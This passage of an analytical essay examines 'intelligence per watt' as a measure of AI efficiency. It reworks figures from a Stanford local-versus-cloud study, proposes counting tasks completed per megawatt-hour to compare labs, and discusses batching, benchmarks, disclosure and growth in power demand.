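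Judging chat answers is the least certain part of the design. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in its appendix but Qwen3-235B in its list of limitations. On WildChat, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.2% and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 scored 81.9%. On the other three datasets, GPT-5 was ahead by 8 to 18 percentage points. Either everyday chat prompts are so easy that a stronger model has no advantage, or the judge's scores reflect something other than quality. The first explanation would support the case for local models and the second would weaken it, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

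### The 5.3-fold gain

For each year from 2023 to 2025, the team paired the best local model with the best local chip. Dividing the success rate by IPW gives the average power draw, which the paper doesn't list for these pairs:

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | IPW | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.000792 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
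| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

For the first and last rows the calculation is

2023: 0.232 ÷ 0.000792 ≈ 293 W

2025: 0.713 ÷ 0.00418 ≈ 171 W

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of 71.3 ÷ 23.2 ≈ 3.1, while power fell by a factor of 293 ÷ 171 ≈ 1.7. Together they give

3.1 × 1.7 ≈ 5.3

Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the factor of 3.1 to better models and the factor of 1.7 to better chips. A comparison on Nvidia's data-center chips gave the same split. Replacing Mixtral with GPT-OSS-120B on the same H100 raised accuracy per watt 3.1 times, and moving GPT-OSS-120B from the H100 to a newer Blackwell chip raised it 1.7 times. The two causes are harder to separate on local machines. The 2023 card had 24 GB of memory, so some of the accuracy gain was possible only because the Mac could hold a much larger model.

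A 5.3-fold gain in two years means that IPW doubled about every ten months, almost twice as fast as Koomey's historical trend. IPW can't keep rising that fast for long on the same test because accuracy can't exceed 100%, whereas computations per kilowatt-hour were nowhere near a limit. Starting from 71.3%, a perfect model would raise IPW only 1.4-fold at the same power. Any further gain would have to come from lower power, unless researchers switched to a harder test, whose scores they couldn't compare directly with the old ones.

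The gain per joule is much larger, at 18 times, because it also counts faster answers:

gain per joule = gain in accuracy × fall in power × fall in time

18 ≈ 3.1 × 1.7 × 3.4

If both results cover the same period, answers took less than a third as long in 2025 as in 2023. This 3.4-fold speedup is a rough figure, because the paper describes the gain per joule as 16 months of progress and the gain per watt as two years. The team combines the savings in power and time into a 5.9-fold fall in energy per answer and attributes all of it to better chips. Changes in the models probably account for some of it, since a model that uses fewer parameters for each word can answer faster on the same chip.

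### Why 88.7% coverage is flattering

The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries, counting a query as answered if at least one of the models got it right. To match that figure, a user would need software that could always pick a successful model in advance. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.4% correctly.

Taking the best of many attempts raises a score even when nobody knows anything. Suppose 20 models guess at random on MMLU Pro questions, which have ten options. The chance that at least one of them is right is

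1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

Real models do much better than guessing, and they often make the same mistakes, so luck explains far less of the result. Part of the improvement is real, because different models are good at different subjects. But the study doesn't separate this effect from luck, so 71.4% is a safer estimate of what someone with one good local model could expect.

The same problem affects a comparison with frontier models. The best local answers beat the "best-of-cloud" figure on three of the four datasets, for example by 77.0% to 66.5% on SuperGPQA. On all three, the cloud figure equals the score of the best single frontier model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The local figure therefore seems to be based on many attempts at each question and the cloud figure on only one.

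The appendix also gives a lower estimate of coverage, the share of queries that at least one local model could solve. The estimate is 98.4% for WildChat and 63.0% for NaturalReasoning, an average of 80.7%. The main results give 88.3% for NaturalReasoning. A smaller set of models might explain the difference. Coverage also varies by subject within NaturalReasoning, where local models could solve 80.4% of education questions and 40.8% of architecture and engineering questions.

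### Local chips and data-center chips

The team ran the same Qwen3 models on local and data-center chips. Multiplying the IPJ figures by 3.6 million converts them into correct answers per kilowatt-hour:

| Chip | IPW, Qwen3-8B | IPW, Qwen3-32B | Correct answers per kWh, Qwen3-8B | Correct answers per kWh, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 0.00163 | 0.00197 | 137 | 126 |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.00227 | 0.00275 | 314 | 213 |
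| SambaNova SN40L | Not given | 0.00351 | Not given | 817 |

The B200, a data-center chip, has 1.4 times the IPW of the M4 Max. Each model's success rate is the same on both chips, so the difference comes entirely from power, which the figures imply is 353 watts for the M4 Max and 253 watts for the B200. Per joule, the B200 leads by 1.6 to 2.3 times, depending on the model, because it also answers faster. SambaNova's SN40L does best on both measures, but the team thanks SambaNova for support, which is a reason to want an independent test.

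Intelligence per watt (IPW) and correct answers per kilowatt-hour rank the models differently. On a B200, all four Qwen3 models draw about 253 watts, so IPW ranks them by accuracy and the largest scores highest. But Qwen3-8B gives 314 correct answers per kilowatt-hour, compared with 213 for Qwen3-32B, because the larger model takes much longer to answer.

The power figures for the Mac look too high. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 145 watts for an entire M4 Max computer, measured at the wall. That model has 36 GB of memory and a smaller version of the chip, and Apple's test may not push the GPU as hard as an AI model does. Still, it would be surprising if the GPU in the team's machine alone drew 353 watts. The study's results are also hard to reconcile with one another, since they imply 171 watts for the same chip when it runs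 GPT-OSS-120B.

These doubts are large enough to affect the main conclusions. If the Mac really drew 145 watts while running Qwen3-32B, its IPW would be

0.695 ÷ 145 ≈ 0.0048

That is 1.7 times the B200's score, so the local chip would be ahead. The gain since 2023 is uncertain for the same reason. It would be 6.2 times using 145 watts for the 2025 row, but only 2.6 times using 353 watts. The increase in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3% is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the power readings.

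Even without this problem, a 1.4-fold lead is small compared with the possible errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that power readings from software can be off by 10 to 15%. If the reading was 15% too high for the Mac and 15% too low for the B200, the true lead would be

1.4 × 0.85 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.03

Leaving out the power used by the rest of the system probably also favors the data-center chip. At full load, a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers draws about 2.4 times as much power as its GPUs alone. A desktop computer also has overhead, but it has no chillers or network of switches to run.

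### Tasks with many steps

Labs increasingly sell agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. In a later version of the study, the team tested a few open models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 80 from TerminalBenchV2, which tests work at the command line. They used the Mac and a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. These are the results for the model MiniMax-M2.5 on TerminalBenchV2:

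| Measure | Apple M4 Max | Eight Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average power | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time per task | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy per task | 6,580 J | 2,300 J |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00127 | 0.000345 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.000057 | 0.000173 |

The Mac is 3.7 times better per watt, and the server is 3.0 times better per joule. In all four cases where a model ran on both machines, the Mac was better per watt and the server was better per joule, each by a factor of 2.5 to 4.4.

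Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that the patterns from single-turn queries carry over to agents. This holds per joule, where data-center hardware scored higher in both tests. Per watt, the B200 beat the Mac on single-turn queries, but the Mac beat the data-center hardware on agent tasks. The main reason is that the agent test compared the Mac with eight data-center chips instead of one, and the eight together draw over 1,000 watts. The server used that power to finish the work eleven times faster, but IPW does not account for speed.

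The team calls this part of the study a sanity check because 245 tasks is a small sample. The Mac also ran compressed versions of the models to fit in its memory. Two seconds is a very short time for an agent to finish a command-line task, so the times may be averages over many tasks running at once. If so, the server benefited from batching and the Mac may not have.

### Other limits and missing models

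The November 2025 blog post lists other kinds of work that the main study left out, including multi-step planning and reading long documents. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say local models are known to trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points in such areas. The study also covers only text, not images, audio or video.

Software settings can change the scores without any change of model or chip. On the Mac, switching between three common programs for running models moved IPW by 3 to 12%, although the ranking of models stayed nearly the same. Numerical precision matters much more. Storing Qwen3-14B's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 cut its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0% and its energy use by a factor of 3.23. Its accuracy per joule therefore rose by a factor of

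(49.0 ÷ 54.5) × 3.23 ≈ 2.9

That is nearly as large as the 3.1-fold gain the team credits to two years of better models, so a fair comparison requires knowing each model's precision.

The study's biggest gap is that it gives no IPW for any proprietary frontier model. It reports the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not their power use. *Can Local AI Stand In for the Cloud?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests this is because outsiders don't know how much power these models draw. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run them in data centers where the team couldn't take readings.

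By late 2026 those three models are also out of date. The main study stops at October 2025, so it lacks even accuracy figures for current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The agent tests added a few newer open models, including MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5, but none from the most recent generation. The local hardware has also changed. Apple's *Mac Studio* page now lists the computer with M5 Max and M5 Ultra chips.

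## Whether intelligence per watt can rank competing AI labs

Suppose two labs each have 1 GW and neither can get more for two years. The lab that gets more useful work from each watt can serve more customers, run more experiments, or both. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, compared intelligence per watt (IPW) to a car's miles per gallon. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the labs such a measure would rank.

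Intelligence per watt is much harder to measure than miles per gallon. A mile is the same distance for every car, but AI models do tasks of very different difficulty, and a single chip often works on many tasks at once.

### What executives say about output per watt

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that power always limits AI data centers, so nothing matters more for a company's revenue than tokens per watt (Morgan Stanley's *Jensen Huang*, 2026). Tokens are the words or parts of words that models read and write. At the Computex trade show in 2026, Huang told buyers not to choose a worse design just because its chips are cheaper (CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on energy efficiency*).

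Huang sells the chips he says customers should judge this way, and his argument gives them a reason to replace chips that still work and to pay more for Nvidia's than for a rival's. In August 2025, Nvidia said its GB300 systems were 10 to 50 times as energy-efficient as its previous generation, Hopper. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the company didn't say which workloads or levels of accuracy the claim applied to.

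Cloud companies also include cost in the ratio. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in late 2025 that it was maximizing "tokens per dollar per watt", and CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reports the same goal a quarter later. Cost matters to a company that buys chips from several suppliers and also designs its own, because an efficient chip can still be too expensive. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported 40% better performance per watt when it ran its own models on its Maia 200 chip, but it didn't specify the baseline.

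The heads of labs have said less. Elon Musk replied to a post about the Stanford study that "Intelligence/Joule will keep improving", according to Benzinga's *Why Elon Musk Thinks AI Is Getting Cheaper, Not Just Smarter*. TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, an unofficial interview summary, reports that OpenAI is designing its own inference chip to be the cheapest per watt, not the fastest.

Ranking labs by intelligence per watt assumes that power is the limit, but in late 2026 chips are probably scarcer than power worldwide. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* describes software that runs chips at their most efficient speed instead of their fastest, so a 500 MW site can hold up to 30% more of them. This suits a lab with spare chips and no spare power. A lab with spare power and too few chips should run each chip as fast as it can, even though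 this lowers its output per watt.

### How a weak model can win

Take a small model that gets 30% of answers right at 20 watts and a large one that gets 90% right at 200 watts. Their IPW scores are

small model: 0.30 ÷ 20 = 0.015

large model: 0.90 ÷ 200 = 0.0045

The small model scores more than three times as high, although it gets most answers wrong. A device that drew 1 watt and guessed at random on a test with ten options per question would score higher still, at 0.1, because it would be right 10% of the time.

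This matters less on a laptop, the kind of device the Stanford team had in mind, because its power is fixed and its owner can see whether the answers are good enough. But a lab's customers won't accept a model that is wrong 70% of the time just because it uses little power.

Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, IPW understates improvements in models that are already highly accurate. If a lab raises accuracy from 90% to 99% at the same power, its IPW rises by only 10%, but its model makes a tenth as many mistakes, which is a large improvement for a customer who has to check every answer.

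An average also gives easy and hard questions the same weight. A model that solves 900 easy problems out of 1,000 gets the same score as one that solves 800 easy problems and 100 that no other model can solve. Labs compete mostly on the hard problems. Clark likens the single questions in the Stanford test to everyday searches, such as how to change a bike tire. Heavy users, by contrast, have long exchanges with a model about much harder problems.

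### Tasks completed per megawatt-hour

A fairer measure would count the tasks a lab completes to a fixed standard per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity entering its data center. For a coding task, the standard could be that the program passes a set of tests the model hasn't seen. Wrong answers would not count, however little electricity the model used to produce them.

One MWh is 3.6 billion joules. Dividing by the PUE gives the energy that reaches the computing equipment, and the rest follows in three steps:

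tasks per MWh = (3.6 billion ÷ PUE) × tokens per joule ÷ tokens per attempt × success rate

Here are two invented labs, both with a PUE of 1.2:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for computing, per facility MWh | 3 billion joules | 3 billion joules |
| Tokens per joule | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens produced | 6 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Attempts | 300,000 | 375,000 |
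| Success rate | 60% | 75% |
| Tasks completed | 180,000 | 281,250 |
| Failed attempts | 120,000 | 93,750 |

Lab A scores twice as high as Lab B on Huang's measure, but Lab B completes 56% more tasks because its model needs fewer tokens and succeeds more often. Lab A could match Lab B's output with the same chips if it trained its model to finish in 12,800 tokens instead of 20,000.

Microsoft reports a saving of this kind, saying its coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash cut median token use by 10% for developers. At the same tokens per joule, that allows 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as many attempts from the same energy, a gain that a count of tokens per watt wouldn't show.

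Tokens appear twice in the formula and cancel out, so a lab could omit them and report its facility energy per attempt, which is 3.3 watt-hours for Lab A and 2.7 for Lab B. Dividing by the success rate gives 5.6 watt-hours per completed task for Lab A and 3.6 for Lab B. Omitting tokens also avoids the problem that labs split text into tokens differently, so one lab's token may be longer than another's.

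The ranking holds only for the tasks in the test. Suppose that on a harder set, Lab A uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while Lab B uses 30,000 and succeeds 10% of the time:

Lab A: 6 billion ÷ 60,000 × 0.30 = 30,000 tasks

Lab B: 3 billion ÷ 30,000 × 0.10 = 10,000 tasks

Lab A now leads by three to one. Combining the two results requires deciding how many easy tasks one hard task is worth. Tasks could be weighted by the time a skilled person would need for them or by the price customers pay. Neither weighting is neutral, so it would be more honest to publish a separate figure for each level of difficulty.

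### Batching

To write each token, a chip has to read much of the model from memory. When it answers 64 requests together, it can use the same reading for many of them, so each answer takes much less energy than it would alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-center chip running 64 requests at once delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as the same chip running one.

Researchers at the chip maker Graphcore, in a review of the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, object that its main tests, with one request at a time, are nothing like a large service, which has to keep its chips busy to cover its costs. If the batching gain applies in full to the B200, and the Mac still handles one request at a time, the B200's lead per joule grows from between 1.6 and 2.3 times to

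1.6 × 11 ≈ 18 times, up to 2.3 × 20 = 46 times

This range is rough because the gain from batching depends on the model and the chip. Even so, the gain is far larger than most of the differences the study reports between chips.

IPW handles batching badly. Imagine a chip that draws 250 watts with one request and 800 watts with 64, and gets 70% of answers right either way:

one request: 0.70 ÷ 250 = 0.0028

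64 requests, whole chip: 0.70 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.0009

64 requests, power shared out: 0.70 ÷ (800 ÷ 64) = 0.056

Batching makes the chip look three times worse or 20 times better, depending on how the tester assigns the power. Tasks per MWh avoids this ambiguity because it divides all the work by all the energy.

Batching also slows each user's response, since the requests share one chip. A lab that sells fast answers can't batch as much and uses more energy per token, so two labs should be compared at the same speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that compares chips this way. According to Nvidia, the benchmark's easiest level for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro requires about 30 tokens a second and a first token within 10 seconds, and the hardest requires 300 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds.

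### Which energy to count

A lab could measure energy at the chip, the server or the utility meter. At full load, about 40% of the power entering a GB200 site reaches the GPUs. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* puts the share that may turn into useful AI work at about 60%. One possible reason for the difference is that only one figure counts the power used by the processors and memory around the GPUs as useful.

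This choice alone could reverse a ranking. The computing equipment at a GB200 site draws about 1.74 times as much as the GPUs alone. If Lab A used such equipment and counted only the chips' own energy, its figure would rise to

180,000 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 376,000 tasks per MWh

It would appear to beat Lab B's 281,250, although its service had not changed. The only fair way to compare how well labs use a limited power supply is to measure power at the meter and add any generated on site.

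PUE differs between sites. Nvidia gives about 1.25 for its Blackwell systems and 1.1 for the newer Vera Rubin, which uses only liquid cooling. All else equal, that reduction would allow 14% more tasks per MWh. These are the vendor's own figures, and peak PUE is likely to be higher.

Tasks per MWh also doesn't measure unused capacity. A lab that runs at 80% of its capacity gets a third more work from a connection of the same size than one that runs at 60%, even if both complete the same number of tasks per MWh. When connections are scarce, a better measure would be tasks per year for each megawatt of contracted capacity.

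### Energy for training and failed experiments

So far the comparison covers only inference, which was about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Adding the final training run would still leave out most research computing. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used less than 25% of research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, as Ostrovsky reports. The rest went to experiments, failed ideas and models the companies never released.

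Suppose Lab A spends half its energy on inference and Lab B spends 30%. Per MWh of all the energy they use, they complete

Lab A: 180,000 × 0.5 = 90,000 tasks

Lab B: 281,250 × 0.3 = 84,375 tasks

Lab A is now slightly ahead. But Lab B may be using the other 70% to develop a model that will be far better next year, so this version of the measure penalizes a lab for investing in research. Leaving research out has the opposite fault, because a lab could use enormous amounts of energy to train a small, efficient model and report only the energy used to run it.

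Spreading the research energy over all the tasks a model ever completes would be fairer in principle, but nobody knows how many tasks that will be until the lab retires the model. It would also make a popular model look more efficient than an identical one with fewer users. The most useful report would give inference and research energy separately and leave readers to combine them.

### What existing benchmarks measure

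Several benchmarks already measure AI performance together with power use. The best known come from MLCommons, an industry group that runs the MLPerf tests. MLPerf Power requires companies to measure a system's power during the test, but few take part. The September 2025 round of inference tests received two power submissions, one from Lenovo for a data-center system and one from GATEOverflow for a smaller device (insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025)).

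Labs are harder to rank when companies are missing from the benchmark results. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google skipped at least two rounds of MLPerf's inference tests. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use Google's TPUs, so the results from those rounds leave out hardware that two of the leading labs depend on.

MLCommons also has a newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, which sends requests to a running service as a customer would. Companies can submit results at any time instead of in fixed rounds, as MLCommons (2026) explains. In November, Nvidia (2026) reported results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on long coding and office tasks. Both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens a second:

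| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.89 kW |
| Tokens per joule | 0.037 | 0.41 |

The last row is tokens per second divided by watts, which equals tokens per joule. Vera Rubin's figure was about 11 times as high, largely because it could handle 21 times as many requests at once without falling below the minimum speed. MLCommons hasn't yet verified the Vera Rubin result. The comparison also uses provisioned power, the amount set aside for each system, which may differ from the amount it drew.

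This is a good test of chips because both systems run the same model and the benchmark checks that speed doesn't reduce the quality of the answers. But a better chip gives one lab an advantage over another only if the other can't get it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Nvidia's Blackwell racks, according to Nvidia. Those two labs differ mainly in their models, the software that runs them and any chips they don't share, and none of the published results covers a leading lab's own model.

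Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf comes closer to counting useful work. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt. In the first results, in June 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell systems led and far outperformed Hopper. According to Nvidia, the benchmark simulates the time the agents' tools take instead of running them. Because the sessions are recordings, the score is the same whether or not the agent solved the problem. Multiplying agents per megawatt by the number of tasks each agent finishes in an hour would give tasks per MWh, but only for a lab that published its success rate.

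Companies have also given figures for energy per request. Altman said that a ChatGPT request uses 0.34 watt-hours, according to TechRound. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours includes a share of the energy for developing the model. In requests per MWh, these are

1,000,000 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 2.9 million

1,000,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 million

The two figures cover different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Neither can rank labs, because a lab could lower its energy per request by giving shorter and worse answers. Agents also use much more energy per request than a free chatbot, so a lab with many programmers among its customers would look wasteful.

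### How much the result depends on the test

Software raised performance per watt on the model DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month, according to an article in which Nvidia says nobody can game the measure. The gain is legitimate, because anyone who runs DeepSeek V4 with the new software benefits. But it is much larger than the 1.56-fold gap between Labs A and B, so a ranking could change within weeks. A lab that had spent a month tuning for the test would also have a big advantage over one that hadn't.

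Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits software with up to 1.6 times higher performance over the half year between two versions of the main inference test in 2026.

The choice of model changes the result just as much. Nvidia's figures for the gain in output per watt from Hopper to GB300 are up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6, 20 on GLM5.1, 25 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50 on DeepSeek-R1. In a separate MLPerf test, 288 GB300 chips produced about 2.49 million tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, according to The Decoder. Per chip, the two GB300 results are

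DeepSeek-R1: 2,490,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 8,600 tokens a second

Kimi K3: 2,210 ÷ 48 ≈ 46 tokens a second

The DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 results differ by almost 190 times on the same kind of chip. The DeepSeek-R1 test had no limit on response time, while the Kimi K3 test involved long agent sessions and a minimum speed. A lab that quoted tokens per watt from the first kind of test could look more than 100 times as efficient as a lab that used the second kind.

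A fair test also has to resemble the work customers pay for. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. In the coding and office sessions that MLPerf Endpoints uses, the text an agent has to take into account grows from a median of about 30,000 tokens at its first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. Systems save energy by storing the results of processing earlier text instead of processing it again. A test of single questions, like Stanford's main one, can't measure how well each lab does this.

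If a test's questions are public, a lab can train its model on them or store the answers. It could also run the test on a special version of its service, with larger batches or lower precision than customers get. Testers can guard against both by writing new tasks for each round and sending them through ordinary customer accounts, so that the lab can't tell the tasks apart from paid work.

### What labs would have to disclose

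An outside tester with a customer account can already measure many of the formula's inputs. The tester can send a thousand new tasks to each lab, check the answers, and record the time and the number of tokens billed. But only the lab or its cloud provider can supply the facility energy used for each attempt.

For a figure that others could check, a lab would have to publish

- the electricity its inference service used over a set period, measured at the meter and including on-site power;
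- the number of requests and tokens it handled in that period, for each model and speed;
- the electricity it used for research and training, including abandoned work;
- its rule for dividing the energy of shared equipment between customers and models.

The last item matters because labs share or rent most of their chips. Anthropic's models run on several kinds of chips in buildings that belong to different companies, so Anthropic would need meter readings from every building. Texas now requires new data center projects to disclose their electricity use, but a building's total doesn't show which lab's model used the power or what work the model did with it.

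Labs have a commercial reason not to disclose their energy use per token. Anyone who knows that figure and the type of chip can estimate how long the chip ran, and so roughly what an answer cost to produce. Comparing that cost with the public price gives an estimate of the lab's profit margin. An independent auditor could see the full data in confidence and publish only the tasks completed per MWh, perhaps as a range. Cloud companies hold much of the data and might cooperate if large customers asked, though a lab with a poor score would have reason to object.

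### Whether capability or revenue matters more

Even if the industry's total power supply is fixed, a single lab may still be able to get more. In August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million a year for each megawatt, while computing costs $10 to $15 million (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*). A lab with that margin can outbid others for capacity. Patel said that OpenAI started the year with 2 GW and Anthropic with slightly less, and he expected both to end it with more than 5 GW. If he is right, each lab would gain far more from extra capacity than from a modest lead in efficiency.

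A lab can also earn more per megawatt while completing fewer tasks. Suppose Lab B charges 2 cents for each easy task and Lab A charges 50 cents for each hard one:

Lab B: 281,250 × $0.02 = $5,625 per MWh

Lab A: 30,000 × $0.50 = $15,000 per MWh

Lab A completes about a ninth as many tasks but brings in 2.7 times as much revenue. For comparison, Patel's $50 million a year comes to about $5,700 per MWh. Measuring revenue takes care of how to weight easy and hard tasks, because customers weight them when they decide what to pay.

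Revenue per megawatt depends on which capacity is counted. Patel's highest figure appears to apply to capacity that serves paying customers. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that Anthropic had $10.9 billion of revenue in its first profitable quarter, or $43.6 billion at a yearly rate. If the company's total capacity was about 3 GW by then, it earned about $15 million per megawatt at that rate, less than a third of Patel's figure. Revenue also depends on brand, contracts and how many users a lab serves for free. No lab has confirmed Patel's estimates, and his firm, SemiAnalysis, sells estimates of this kind.

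Efficiency matters most when comparing models that can do the same work. Tunguz points out that GLM-5.3-Flash, a small open model, scores 57 points on a broad index of AI ability, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, at a cost 90 to 97% lower. Customers who need only that level have little reason to pay for the larger model. But the best models had reached 63 points by then, and a customer whose problem requires a 63-point model can't solve it by running a weaker one many times.

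Both ratios can also understate a lab's competitive position. Patel notes that when labs hold back their strongest models for safety reasons, their revenue per megawatt stalls, even though the models are no worse. A lab that used such a model mainly for its own research would complete few customer tasks and earn little revenue per megawatt, but it might still be ahead of its rivals.

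## Whether better efficiency eases the need for power

More useful work per watt helps a lab that can't get more power. It reduces the need for new power plants only if efficiency improves faster than the labs' demand for computing grows, and so far it hasn't.

### How fast power has to grow

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 held it in September 2024 with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware does about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, so power has to supply the rest:

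3.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.3 times a year

At that rate, power doubles about every ten months, the same pace Epoch AI has measured for record IT power. Growth was slightly slower between 2019 and 2025, when the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year (Epoch AI).

OpenAI's growth in computing power also came mostly from using more electricity. Its power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year (Epoch AI). Each watt therefore provided 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Measured in doublings, more power accounts for about 79% of the growth and better hardware for 21%.

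If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, a lab with fixed power could about double its computing in two years by replacing all its chips. A rival whose computing kept growing 3.3 times a year would have about 11 times its starting amount after the same two years.

Growth in the world's AI computing capacity may be slowing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth in total capacity slows to that rate and computing per watt improves 1.4 times a year, power would still have to grow about 1.8 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4), doubling every 14 months.

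### Gains that computing speed leaves out

Calculations per watt understate how much better new chips are at running agents. Agents also depend on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes both into account. With this index, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Combined with the usual gain in chip efficiency, that gives

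(4.6 ÷ 2.6) × 1.4 ≈ 2.5 times as much agent work per watt

This figure is rough because 1.4 is a long-run average, not a measurement of the chips sold that year. If it is right, a lab with fixed power could double its agent work in about nine months by replacing its chips. Better software adds to the gain, as do smaller models that can do work that once required large ones.

The price of AI reflects all these improvements. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6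 Luna.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

### Why a fall in price isn't an equal fall in energy

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Most of what a customer pays covers hardware, other costs and profit, all of which can fall without any energy savings.

Suppose a lab charges $1.00 for a task, made up of 50 cents of profit, 45 cents for hardware and 5 cents for electricity. Competition then wipes out the profit, and chips that cost half as much, but use the same power, halve the hardware cost:

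before: 50 + 45 + 5 = 100 cents

after: 0 + 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 cents

The price has fallen 3.6-fold, but energy use hasn't changed. A smaller model lowers both because it needs less computing for each answer.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up, so the early fall may partly reflect shrinking profits. The later rate is probably closer to the fall in the cost of producing an answer, though cheaper hardware still contributes to it.

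The best direct evidence on energy is the 18-fold rise in accuracy per joule in the Stanford study of local machines. That is a 4- to 9-fold rise per year, depending on whether it took two years or 16 months. Even if doubtful power readings exaggerate the gain, energy per correct answer on a fixed test has probably fallen much faster than 1.4-fold a year. Total power use has kept rising because labs and their customers move on to larger models and longer tasks.

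### Moving work out of the data center

The most hopeful case is that ordinary computers such as laptops could take over much of the work by answering easy questions, leaving labs' data centers for the hard ones. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (May 2026), Saad-Falcon and Narayan argued that AI would become "hybrid by design, local by default". They said open models trailed the best cloud models by 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. Epoch AI similarly found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

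Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated such a system for 80.2 million queries over 24 hours. For each query, a software router could pick either one of four small models running on a Mac or Qwen3-235B, a large open model running on an Nvidia H200. The Mac answered one query at a time, while the H200 handled 16 at once. In the baseline, every query went to the large model.

| Router | Energy saved | Computing saved | Cost saved |
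|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The saving with an imperfect router is almost exactly the saving with a perfect router multiplied by the imperfect router's accuracy, for example 0.8 × 80.4 = 64.3. This follows from an assumption that every mistake sends a query to the large model, which wastes energy but gives a good answer. A real router would also send some hard questions to small models, and users would get worse answers or have to ask again.

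The energy figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. With perfect routing, 19.3% of queries still go to the large model. If these use as much energy as the average query, they account for 19.3% of the baseline. An 80.4% saving leaves total energy use at 19.6% of the baseline, so only 0.3% remains for all the answers on the Mac. That is implausibly little, so the figure is more believable as a saving inside the data center than overall.

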